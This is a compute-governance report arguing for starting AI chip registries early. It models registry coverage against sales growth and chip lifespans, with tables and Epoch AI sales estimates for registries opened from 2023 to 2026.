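# Chip turnover and the case for registering AI chips early

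## What a registry of new AI chips records, and why its starting date matters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models in data centers. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs are examples. The graphics card in a gaming computer does similar arithmetic but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses that difference to distinguish the two. The leading AI chips cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each in 2023, according to the magazine Asterisk. They make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate given in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

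A chip registry records who owns each AI chip. Researchers have proposed several since 2023, some to stop smuggling and others to enforce limits on AI development, including a complete halt at the frontier. A new-chip registry covers only chips made or sold after a starting date, so it begins empty and grows as new chips leave the factory. Its usefulness when a government needs it depends on how long it has been running.

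### Why a halt depends on knowing who has the chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, which then have to exchange results at every step. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Shavit's figures put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10^23 operations, which ten H100s could do in a year. By the same figures, a projected run of 1.3 × 10^28 operations would occupy about 412,000 H100s for a year. Both counts assume that every chip runs at full capacity the whole time, so real runs need more chips.

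AI chips differ in speed, so counting them can mislead. To add up different models, this report measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. The stock is the combined computing power of all working AI chips, in H100-equivalents.

If governments agreed to halt frontier AI development, the authority in charge could do little about algorithms or data, which are easy to copy. Chips are easier to police. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large clusters are detectable, that governments can physically keep chips away from someone, and that computing power is simple to measure. A few companies also dominate key steps of chip production.

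But most chips that run models for customers can also train new ones, so data centers would still hold the hardware for a forbidden training run after the halt began. The owners would say that they were only serving existing models, and somebody would have to check. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers train no AI and the chip supply chain has narrow bottlenecks. Checking also matters before a halt. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify each other's compliance.

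One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives its parties 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate the chip clusters it covers. An authority with a good registry would start with a list of owners instead of having to compile one during those 120 days.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Shavit published the first full design for a chip registry in 2023 and called it a "chip-owner directory". It was part of a larger scheme in which chips would log traces of their own activity and inspectors would read the logs for signs of a forbidden training run. Inspectors couldn't check every chip, so they would need a list from which to draw a random sample.

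The registry begins at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, which efficient training chips require, so monitors could count the output there. Firms in a less concentrated part of the industry then cut and package the wafers. Shavit wanted secure, verifiable transport at each step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that went missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the registry links the chip's unique ID to that owner and needs an update whenever someone resells or damages the chip. If an owner reports many chips lost or destroyed, the authority investigates whether the report is true.

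Later proposals worked out the parts Shavit had sketched briefly. IDs are easy at first, because manufacturers already put serial numbers on their chips, which *Asterisk* described as relatively hard to remove. Sastry and colleagues wanted research into sturdier identifiers, such as ways of fingerprinting the physical device. For reporting, Belfield thought six companies would be enough for a minimal start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield's plan would then add audits, followed by hardware features such as location verification, which lets an authority check where a chip is after its sale.

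*OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a design for an international body to keep the register, requires the buyer to confirm each resale, since a seller could otherwise claim to have sold chips that were still in its own racks. Both sides would report the sale within about seven days. The register would also include rentals, because many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. The manufacturer would pay a deposit of, say, 5% of the chip's price, and whoever owns the chip would get it back in installments over five years. An unclaimed deposit would suggest that the chip's record is no longer accurate.

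A chip is retired when it fails, is scrapped or is permanently switched off. The draft treaty treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until its monitoring body has certified their destruction. Without such a rule, the simplest way to hide a chip would be to falsely report that it had been retired.

How many chips would inspectors have to look at? CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, did the arithmetic for a registry of exported chips. Its aim was to catch diversion, the movement of chips to places or owners that export rules forbid. Let S be the total number of chips, N the smallest number of missing chips that the authority wants to be sure of noticing, and p the confidence it wants. One random draw fails to hit a missing chip with probability 1 − N/S, so the number of draws required is

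n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million chips are missing, inspectors need to sample 229 chips to have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of the missing ones. Repeating this every six months means about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000.

Shavit's scheme is harder to carry out because inspectors must detect individual training runs, which can occupy a much smaller share of the world's chips. If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. At a thousand chips a year per inspector, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does the comparable job for nuclear material, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

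Both calculations assume that the list is complete. CNAS's S is the whole stockpile of exported controlled chips, and Shavit's ten million is every chip in the world. Sampling from a registry can give excellent assurance about the chips in it, but no number of inspections can give any assurance about the chips missing from it, because inspectors will never draw them.

By 2025 the purpose of these proposals had widened. CNAS had wanted a pilot at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Sastry and colleagues had described an international registry, but worried about how oppressive governments might use it and whether it could avoid burdening small buyers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) tied the idea directly to enforcing a pause in AI development. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier at manufacture,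 and a central database would record its ownership history, transfers and declared use. They noted that most of this would have to be automated because manufacturers make millions of portable chips a year.

### The argument for an early start

The case for setting up a registry long before anyone needs it runs as follows:

1. AI chips wear out or fall out of use within a few years.
2. A government can impose a registration rule on new chips more easily than on chips that companies have already sold.
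3. Therefore, if a new-chip registry starts well before a halt, most of the unregistered chips will have gone by the time the halt begins, and the registry will cover nearly everything that still works.
4. If it starts only shortly before the halt, much of the working hardware will be outside it, and the authority will have to track that hardware down from scratch.

The lead time between the start of the registry and the start of the halt is what matters here. Shavit made a similar point in 2023, that the sooner chipmakers build in hardware for logging and security, the more chips it can apply to. The same applies to a new-chip registry, which also records chips at the factory.

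The second premise has decent support, at least for a chip's first sale. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US registration rule in 2024, found that Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them through the cloud. A rule at the point of manufacture would therefore need the cooperation of only two or three vendors. Reporting every later transfer worldwide would be much harder, because the US would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad, and allies would probably object. Without those reports, the registry's ownership records would become less accurate each year as chips were resold, for new chips as well as old ones.

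Chips already on the market are even harder to register. Shavit warned that hundreds of thousands were in circulation in 2023 and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. *OHGOOD* notes that a borderline chip is much easier to drop from the register later than to trace and add.

The first premise is shakier because "fall out of use" can mean two things. Belfield argued that advanced chips are "hard to stockpile" because a generation goes out of date in years or even months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), using an investigation by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. It also estimates that chips with new built-in security hardware would displace the others at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work.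 A registry could start sooner, since it can use existing serial numbers and needn't wait for a redesign.

These figures, though, describe companies competing to build the best model, which have good reason to drop their older chips. Somebody planning to break a halt may have no such reason. If the halt forbids training runs above a fixed size, old chips remain a concern for as long as enough of them together can reach that size, however powerful the newest hardware is. Chips also usually remain useful after they leave the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that owners can move older ones to less demanding work. The argument for starting early therefore requires old chips to be unusable, not just outdated.

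The first premise depends on a chip's service life, which is the number of years it stays in use with any owner. Service life is easy to confuse with accounting life, which is the number of years over which a company writes off the chip's cost. A chip can easily keep working after its cost has been fully written off.

### Coverage and the untracked remainder

Instead of waiting for old chips to stop working, an authority can hold a census, a one-time count of chips already sold that draws on sales records, declarations and inspections. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expected to need one because even a strict requirement that new chips have tamper-resistant hardware that can prove how their owners use them would leave large quantities of recent, capable chips without it. They were fairly hopeful about counting these,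 since a small number of companies hold most of them. If they are right, a late start would be less of a problem than the early-start argument suggests.

Whichever method an authority uses, it can measure its progress in two ways. Coverage is the share of the working stock that is in the registry. The untracked remainder is the amount of working computing power outside it. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents when a new-chip registry opens, and factories add another 90 million over the following years while no chips retire. Coverage climbs from zero to 90%, but the untracked remainder is still 10 million. New production raises coverage without reducing the remainder, which shrinks only when unregistered chips retire or when someone finds and registers them.

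For enforcing a halt, the chips a registry misses may well matter more than the share it covers. Shavit observed that a monitoring system cannot reliably detect a training run small enough to fit on unmonitored chips. Shavit also expected older chips to matter less as newer ones improved, which is reasonable if the concern is keeping up with an advancing frontier. Under a halt with a fixed limit, however, a registry could cover a high share of chips and still miss enough of them to break the halt.

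Anyone deciding when to start a registry therefore needs to know how fast coverage rises after the starting date and how much working computing power is still outside the registry when the halt begins.

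## A worked model: how fast coverage rises and what remains outside

How quickly a registry's coverage rises depends on how fast chip sales are growing, how long chips last, and what share of new chips it records. A simple model with these inputs estimates both coverage and what remains untracked. The results are rough because real sales grow unevenly and chips don't all last the same amount of time, but they are good enough to show which input matters most.

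### Deriving the formula

Suppose manufacturers sell new computing power at a rate of S on the day the registry opens, and at S × e^(gt) after t years, where g is the growth rate. If sales multiply by G every year, g is the natural logarithm of G, so g is 0.916 when sales multiply by 2.5 every year. Suppose also that every chip works for exactly L years and then stops, and that the registry records every new chip.

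As long as t is less than L, all the registered chips still work, because the oldest of them is only t years old. The registered stock is therefore everything sold since opening day, which is the area under the sales curve from 0 to t:

registered stock = S × (e^(gt) − 1) / g

The working stock is everything sold in the last L years, or the area from t − L to t:

working stock = S × (e^(gt) − e^(g(t − L))) / g

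Coverage is the registered stock divided by the working stock. Dividing both by S × e^(gt) / g leaves

coverage = (1 − e^(−gt)) / (1 − e^(−gL))

S cancels out, so coverage rises as quickly in a large industry as in a small one. When t reaches L, the last unregistered chip retires and coverage reaches 100%.

If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year and chips last five years, then after one year e^(−gt) is 1/2.5, or 0.4, and e^(−gL) is 1/2.5^5, or about 0.01. A registry that started empty would by then cover 0.6/0.99, or about 61%, of the world's AI computing power.

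If sales don't grow at all, the formula turns into zero divided by zero, but as g gets smaller it approaches something much simpler:

coverage = t / L

If sales stay constant and chips last five years, each year's chips make up a fifth of the stock, so coverage rises by 20 percentage points a year.

A fixed life is unrealistic, since some chips fail early and others outlast the average. At the other extreme, chips of every age could retire at the same constant rate, d. If d is 0.25 a year, 22% of any batch has gone after one year, and the average life is 1/d, or four years. The unregistered stock then shrinks by a factor of e^(−dt) while the whole stock grows by a factor of e^(gt). The unregistered share is the ratio between them, so

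coverage = 1 − e^(−(g + d)t)

Growth and retirement affect coverage in the same way in this version, because the formula adds them together. Growth of 2.5 times a year contributes more than three and a half times as much as a retirement rate of 0.25.

The registry may also miss some new chips. If it records only a share c of new computing power, coverage is c times the value given by either formula, so it can never rise above c.

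### Why growth matters more than retirement

The table shows how many years a registry needs to reach 50% and 90% coverage, assuming it records every new chip and each chip has a fixed life.

| Yearly sales growth | 50% coverage, 5-year life | 90% coverage, 3-year life | 90% coverage, 5-year life | 90% coverage, 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.9 |
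| 2.5 times | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

With level sales, the time needed to reach 90% coverage depends on how long chips last. If they last eight years and the authority had planned on five, reaching 90% takes almost three years longer than planned. With sales growing 2.5 times a year, the same mistake adds only about a month. Even if no chip were ever retired, the registry would reach 90% in about two and a half years, because new chips would quickly make up most of the stock.

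The bottom row is closest to recent experience, since Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from the running total in its *AI Chip Sales* database, because it reasons that retirements probably make little difference while deployments are growing. It also notes, in explaining why the data don't go back further, that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With no retirement and growth of 2.5 times a year, the formula gives a share of 84% for chips less than two years old.

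The early-start argument's first premise is that old chips wear out within a few years. Coverage would rise nearly as fast if they didn't, so the argument doesn't need this premise, at least as far as coverage goes.

This depends on the boom continuing. Suppose sales have been growing 2.5 times a year but level off the day the registry opens. With a five-year chip life, coverage after three years is then 77%, instead of the 95% it would be if growth had continued, and reaching 90% takes 4.4 years instead of 2.4. Retirement also becomes much more important. After five years of level sales, coverage is 100% because all the chips sold before the registry opened have been retired. If those chips had kept working, it would be 82%. A government should therefore care more about how long chips last if it expects the boom to fade.

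These figures measure computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful than the last. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. Suppose that computing power grows 2.5 times a year while the number of chips grows only 1.5 times. After one year the registry has 61% of the computing power but only 38% of the chips. Anyone looking for the rest would have to find 62% of the world's chips, most of them older and weaker.

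The stock in the model also includes chips that buyers have not yet switched on, and there are many of these when sales grow this fast. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. With the same delay, about four-fifths of the model's stock is also running, because a stock that grows 2.5 times a year was a fifth smaller three months ago. A registry that records chips at the factory would include the chips waiting in warehouses, which inspectors would miss if they visited only running data centers.

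### What happens if the registry misses a few new chips

Suppose a registry opens when the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, and it records 95% of new chips. Sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and chips last five years. Three years later, the world has 156 million H100-equivalents, and the registry covers 90% of them.

Untracked computing power has grown by about 60% since the registry opened, even though coverage has risen from zero to 90%. Of the original 10 million, 8.5 million still work. The registry has missed 5% of everything sold since it opened, which adds 7.4 million and brings the untracked total to 15.9 million.

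How small does the leak have to be for the remainder to shrink? The unregistered chips that retire this month are the ones that manufacturers sold five years ago, when sales were 1/2.5^5 of their present level, or about 1/98. If the registry misses more than that fraction of this month's sales, it loses more computing power than retirement removes. During the first L years, then, the remainder shrinks only if

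1 − c < 1 / G^L

If computing power grows 2.5 times a year and chips last five years, the registry can miss only about 1% of new computing power, compared with 13% if growth is 1.5 times a year. Faster growth raises coverage sooner, but it also makes the share left outside the registry much more sensitive to new chips that go unregistered.

Two papers bear on whether a registry could miss less than 1% of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of enforcing an international AI agreement, describes a strict regime that would track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. The regime would deny transfers outside it by default and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. The paper argues that covert factories can't make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex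 to build in secret. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Tracking new production would get harder if it spread to more factories and suppliers.

Even without a secret factory, chips could go unregistered if a country made them openly and refused to register them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the 120-day deadline, describes production monitoring as quite feasible, but its notes mention that China has an emerging supply chain. If one large producer stayed out, the leak would be well above 1% and the remainder would grow every year. The draft suggests monitoring several stages of production, including high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached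 to AI chips), processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could then compare counts from different stages, and a gap between the memory delivered and the chips registered would be a sign that some chips had gone unregistered.

### How slowly the old chips disappear

Assume now that the registry is perfect and misses nothing. Its untracked remainder is the stock that existed on opening day, minus whatever has retired or been found since. With a fixed life of L years, the share of that stock still working after t years is

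surviving share = (1 − e^(−g(L − t))) / (1 − e^(−gL))

This is the coverage formula with L − t in place of t, because both formulas give the share of the stock below a certain age. Coverage after two years is the share of the working stock that is less than two years old. If chips last five years, the ones that will still work three years from now are also those less than two years old today. When most of the stock is young, coverage rises quickly because new chips soon become the majority, but the chips left out of the registry were young too, so more of them remain in use for longer.

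The table follows the opening-day stock under a fixed five-year life at three growth rates, and then under a constant retirement rate.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year life, no growth | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 5-year life, growth of 1.5 times | 92% | 81% | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| 5-year life, growth of 2.5 times | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% |
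| Constant retirement rate of 0.25 | 78% | 61% | 47% | 37% | 29% |

If total computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, coverage reaches 95% after three years, but 85% of the computing power left unregistered at the start still works. Most of it stops working in the fifth year, because the average unregistered chip is only about a year old when the registry opens and has about four years left.

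A constant retirement rate gives a very different curve. More than half of the old stock is gone in three years, but 29% is still there after five years and 8% after ten. If the old stock started at 10 million H100-equivalents, the 8% left after ten years would be about 800,000. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, so even the remaining chips could be enough for several runs.

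Part of the difference comes from the average life, which is four years for the constant rate and five for the fixed life. A constant rate of 0.2 also gives an average of five years, and the decline keeps the same general shape, with 55% of the old stock still working after three years and 37% after five. To predict how much of the old stock remains, an authority therefore needs to know both the average life of a chip and whether chips retire at about the same age or a minority lasts much longer.

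The shape of the retirement curve makes much less difference to coverage. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a retirement rate of 0.25 gives coverage of 69% after one year, 90% after two and 97% after three, while a fixed five-year life gives 61%, 85% and 95%. Two registries could report almost the same coverage after three years while one had nearly twice as much of its original untracked computing power left.

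Barnett points out that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips to keep some capacity outside the rules. A stockpile would break the model's assumption that chips retire on schedule, because chips in storage don't wear out from use.

Improvements in training methods also offset the effect of retiring old chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years, while at recent growth rates the amount of unregistered hardware shrinks by only 15%. The remaining unregistered chips could then train much more capable models than they could when the registry opened. Barnett's plan for a halt includes limits on research partly for this reason.

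### What a year of delay costs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the pool of chips without built-in governance hardware grows for as long as that hardware is delayed. Delaying a registry likewise increases the number of chips outside it. In the model, when sales grow steadily, the whole stock grows at the same rate, so each year of delay multiplies the number of chips outside the registry at opening by G. If that number would have been 10 million H100-equivalents without a delay, then with G at 2.5 it is 25 million after a one-year delay and 62.5 million after two years.

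If registration starts a year late, retirement would take almost four and a half years to bring the 25 million unregistered chips back down to 10 million, assuming a five-year chip life. With a constant retirement rate of 0.25 a year, it would take about 3.7 years.

A registry does little to reduce the number of untracked chips it starts with, but an early registry leaves a much smaller remainder than a late one because fewer chips exist when it opens. If the halt comes on a fixed date, starting the registry two years before that date instead of one cuts the untracked computing power from 39% of the stock to 15%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from chips that the earlier registry records as they leave the factory.

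A census is the other way to reduce the remainder, and it is most useful when the registry starts late. A census that found half of the old stock on opening day would halve the remainder at once, whereas waiting for chips to retire would take more than four years at recent growth rates to achieve the same reduction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists tracking existing chips among the measures that need work well before anyone uses them, because these chips lack any sophisticated way of proving where they are.

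### If the halt also stops chip production

The calculations so far are for chip factories that keep running. A halt might close them, which would end the supply of new chips that raises coverage.

The draft treaty treats a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would also prevent the use of new chips for permitted work. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise reserves a complete halt in production for the worst case, which it considers unlikely because so few factories would need monitoring. A halt would still have to be verified, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite imagery and electricity monitoring to confirm that a plant has shut down. It also describes a milder option in which inspectors enforce a limit on the number of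 chips factories make.

Suppose the registry opens, runs for a lead time of t years, and then the halt begins and all production stops. After another s years, the working stock consists of the chips sold before the halt that are still less than L years old. As long as t + s is less than L, none of the registered chips has retired, and

coverage = (1 − e^(−gt)) / (1 − e^(−g(L − s)))

The numerator stays fixed because nobody is adding chips to the registry, so coverage rises only as old chips retire and the denominator shrinks. The table assumes growth of 2.5 times a year before the halt, a five-year chip life and a registry that misses nothing. Its last two columns give the untracked remainder per 100 H100-equivalents working when the halt began.

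| Lead time | Coverage when the halt begins | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | Untracked when the halt begins | Untracked 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 63 | 48 |
| 1 year | 61% | 62% | 64% | 71% | 39 | 24 |
| 2 years | 85% | 86% | 90% | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| 3 years | 95% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

With a lead time of one year, coverage is 61% on the first day of the halt and only 71% three years later. The last unregistered chips retire in the fourth year. With a lead time of six months, more than half of the working stock is still outside the registry after three years. Without a census, the authority is largely limited to the coverage it had when the halt began.

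If factories had kept running and sales had kept growing, the registry with a one-year lead would have reached 98% coverage after three years of the halt. Coverage would have been higher only because the authority would have had far more registered chips to watch. The number of untracked chips would have been the same, because they were all sold before the registry opened. The higher percentage is therefore not a reason to keep the factories open. If the registry leaks, closing the factories leaves fewer untracked chips, since no new chips can escape.

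The outlook for coverage is worse if chips retire at a constant rate. Once production stops, registered and unregistered chips disappear at the same rate, so their proportions stay fixed. With a retirement rate of 0.25 and a lead time of one year, coverage is 69% at that point and stays there indefinitely. The number of unregistered chips still falls, to 47% of its starting level after three years.

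Both versions probably overestimate how fast chips would retire during a production halt. Owners now replace working chips partly because better ones are on sale. If nobody can buy new chips, old ones become more valuable and their owners have good reason to repair them and keep them running. According to the notes to the draft treaty, chip sales are expected to have only a short-term effect on AI development capacity, since the life of an AI chip is "typically only a few years". But at recent growth, the average chip would be about a year old when the halt began, and the halt might well extend every chip's life. If L rose from five years to eight when the halt began, coverage for a registry with a one-year lead would still be only about 61% three years later, because almost no chips would have retired.

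### A published estimate of four years

The same arithmetic as for a registry applies to replacing existing chips with ones that have built-in governance hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that developing the hardware would take 18 months to 4 years and deploying it widely enough would take "a further 4 years", for a total of about 6 to 8 years or more. Ansari fears that this is barely fast enough, because governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

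Ansari credits the four years of deployment to Aarne, Fist and Withers's CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Its summary gives the development estimate of 18 months to 4 years, which covers technical work by leading chip firms to make the security features hard to tamper with, but it has no separate figure for deployment. CNAS expected developing and deploying the mechanisms to take months in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. Ansari gives no growth rate, chip life or coverage target for the four years, so the only way to test the figure is to work backwards to the assumptions that would produce it.

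With a five-year chip life, the model gives 98% coverage after four years if sales grow 2.5 times a year, 92% if they grow 1.5 times a year, and 80% if they stay level. If "sufficiently widespread" means 90% coverage, four years is right when sales grow about 1.35 times a year, but more than a year and a half too long at the recent rate of 2.5 times.

Hardware might take longer than the model suggests, because the model counts from the point when every new chip has the mechanism, and manufacturers can't change all their designs at once. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, points out that Nvidia releases a new data-center design about every one to two years and that built-in hardware would have to wait for that cycle. If factories kept making the old designs for another year and a half, four years would be about right even at recent growth.

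The same post estimates that replacing the chips at major data centers would take perhaps three to five years. This is consistent with Ansari's figure but adds little independent support, because it also leaves out how fast sales would grow. The post attributes to CNAS an estimate that fully tamper-proof hardware would take four to eight years to develop, so the total time depends heavily on how secure the mechanism has to be.

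Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They expect chips with stronger security to take two to five years, including the time needed to "saturate the compute stock", and they allow one to three years for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing hardware. If development alone takes the 18 months to 4 years that CNAS estimated, their range leaves only six months to a year for the new chips to spread through the stock. At recent growth rates, that would bring coverage to between 37% and 61%, well short of saturation. They must have assumed faster development or a lower target.

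A registry avoids most of this waiting because chips already have serial numbers. Ansari rates registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Once manufacturers start reporting every new chip, coverage reaches 90% in 2.4 years at recent growth, or in 3.75 years if growth slows to 1.5 times a year.

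## What chip sales since 2022 imply for registries started in different years

Real chip sales surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown more slowly since, so they don't follow the model's smooth curve. Replacing that curve with actual sales gives the coverage that a new-chip registry would have by the end of 2026 if a government had opened it in January 2023, 2024, 2025 or 2026.

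### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed the H100, in the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the main Blackwell chip, the B200, sells for $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, $11 billion buys about 297,000 chips. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of these chips belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024, which is close to the 201,198 in Epoch AI's table.

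Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China in both cases. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, and Epoch AI hasn't fully explained why.

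Sales by the other makers are harder to estimate. For Google, Epoch AI takes Google's share of the AI revenue of Broadcom, its chip supplier, and divides it by a price per chip estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, the largest Chinese maker in the data, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of its estimates have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two.

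Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. An A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, so real performance can differ.

The middle estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to 19.3 million chips sold from January 2022 to September 2025, equivalent to 16.5 million H100s.

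| Maker | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power | Chips (millions) | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 | 64% | 9.2 | 47% |
| Google | 2.8 | 17% | 5.4 | 28% |
| Amazon | 1.5 | 9% | 2.9 | 15% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | 0.8 | 4% |
| Huawei | 0.6 | 3% | 1.1 | 5% |

Blackwell chips account for 5.7 million of Nvidia's 10.7 million H100-equivalents, although Nvidia had been selling them for less than a year. Hopper chips account for 4.6 million, and the A100 and its Chinese variant for 0.3 million. About two-thirds of Google's total comes from one model, the TPU v6e, which first appears in the table in the third quarter of 2024.

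The published totals have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI's Nvidia data at the time ended in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

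### Two growth rates

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to AI chip sales since the start of 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it reported growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Both rates describe growth in the computing power sold each quarter, not in the whole stock, although Epoch AI calls the January figure growth in "computing capacity". They differ because the January trend includes 2023. In the table, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold that year, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Over the following year, sales by Nvidia and Google, the only makers with data for both years, grew by a factor of 2.9.

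The lower growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, is the better guide to the future because nobody expects growth like 2023's to happen again. At that rate, a new registry would cover 60% of the stock after a year even if no chips retired, compared with 70% if the stock grew 3.3-fold.

### Coverage by starting year

The quarterly table gives these yearly sales, in H100-equivalents:

- 2022: 0.28 million
- 2023: 1.29 million
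- 2024: 5.31 million
- 2025: 13.1 million, which is the 20 million total minus the three earlier years

There is no full-year sales figure for 2026 yet. If sales grew 2.5 times again, they would reach about 32.8 million chips, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Applying that rate to the total of 20 million chips at the end of 2025 gives a similar figure of 52 million.

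Suppose first that no chip ever retires and that the registry records every new one. Its untracked remainder is then everything sold before it opened. For a registry opened in January 2025, that is

0.28 + 1.29 + 5.31 = 6.88 million

and its coverage at the end of 2026 is

1 − 6.88 / 52.8 = 87%

The same calculation for each starting date gives:

| Registry opened | Untracked remainder (millions of H100-equivalents) | Coverage at end of 2025 | Coverage at end of 2026 |
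|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 0.28 | 99% | 99% |
| January 2024 | 1.6 | 92% | 97% |
| January 2025 | 6.9 | 66% | 87% |
| January 2026 | 20 | 0% | 62% |

The table leaves out chips sold before 2022, for which Epoch AI has no data, but they probably add little computing power. If sales had been growing by a factor of only 1.5 a year before then, the earlier chips would total about 0.57 million H100-equivalents. Including them would triple the remainder for the 2023 registry but lower coverage by only about one percentage point for any of the four registries. Epoch AI's data also start only in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The last three made about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, the remainders of the three later registries would be about 0.5 million H100-equivalents higher, and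 their coverage at the end of 2026 would be at most one percentage point lower.

Now suppose that every chip lasts five years. By the end of 2026, the chips sold before 2022 have gone, roughly 0.6 million H100-equivalents by the estimate above. Everything sold since then still works, including the chips missing from Epoch AI's early data, because none of it reaches five years until January 2027. So the numbers in the table stay the same, and the high coverage of the earlier registries comes from growth in sales rather than retirement.

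A shorter chip lifespan wouldn't change coverage much. Epoch AI considers a typical lifespan of three to six years likely. If every chip lasted only three years, coverage would be 90% instead of 87% for the registry opened in January 2025, and 64% instead of 62% for the one opened in January 2026.

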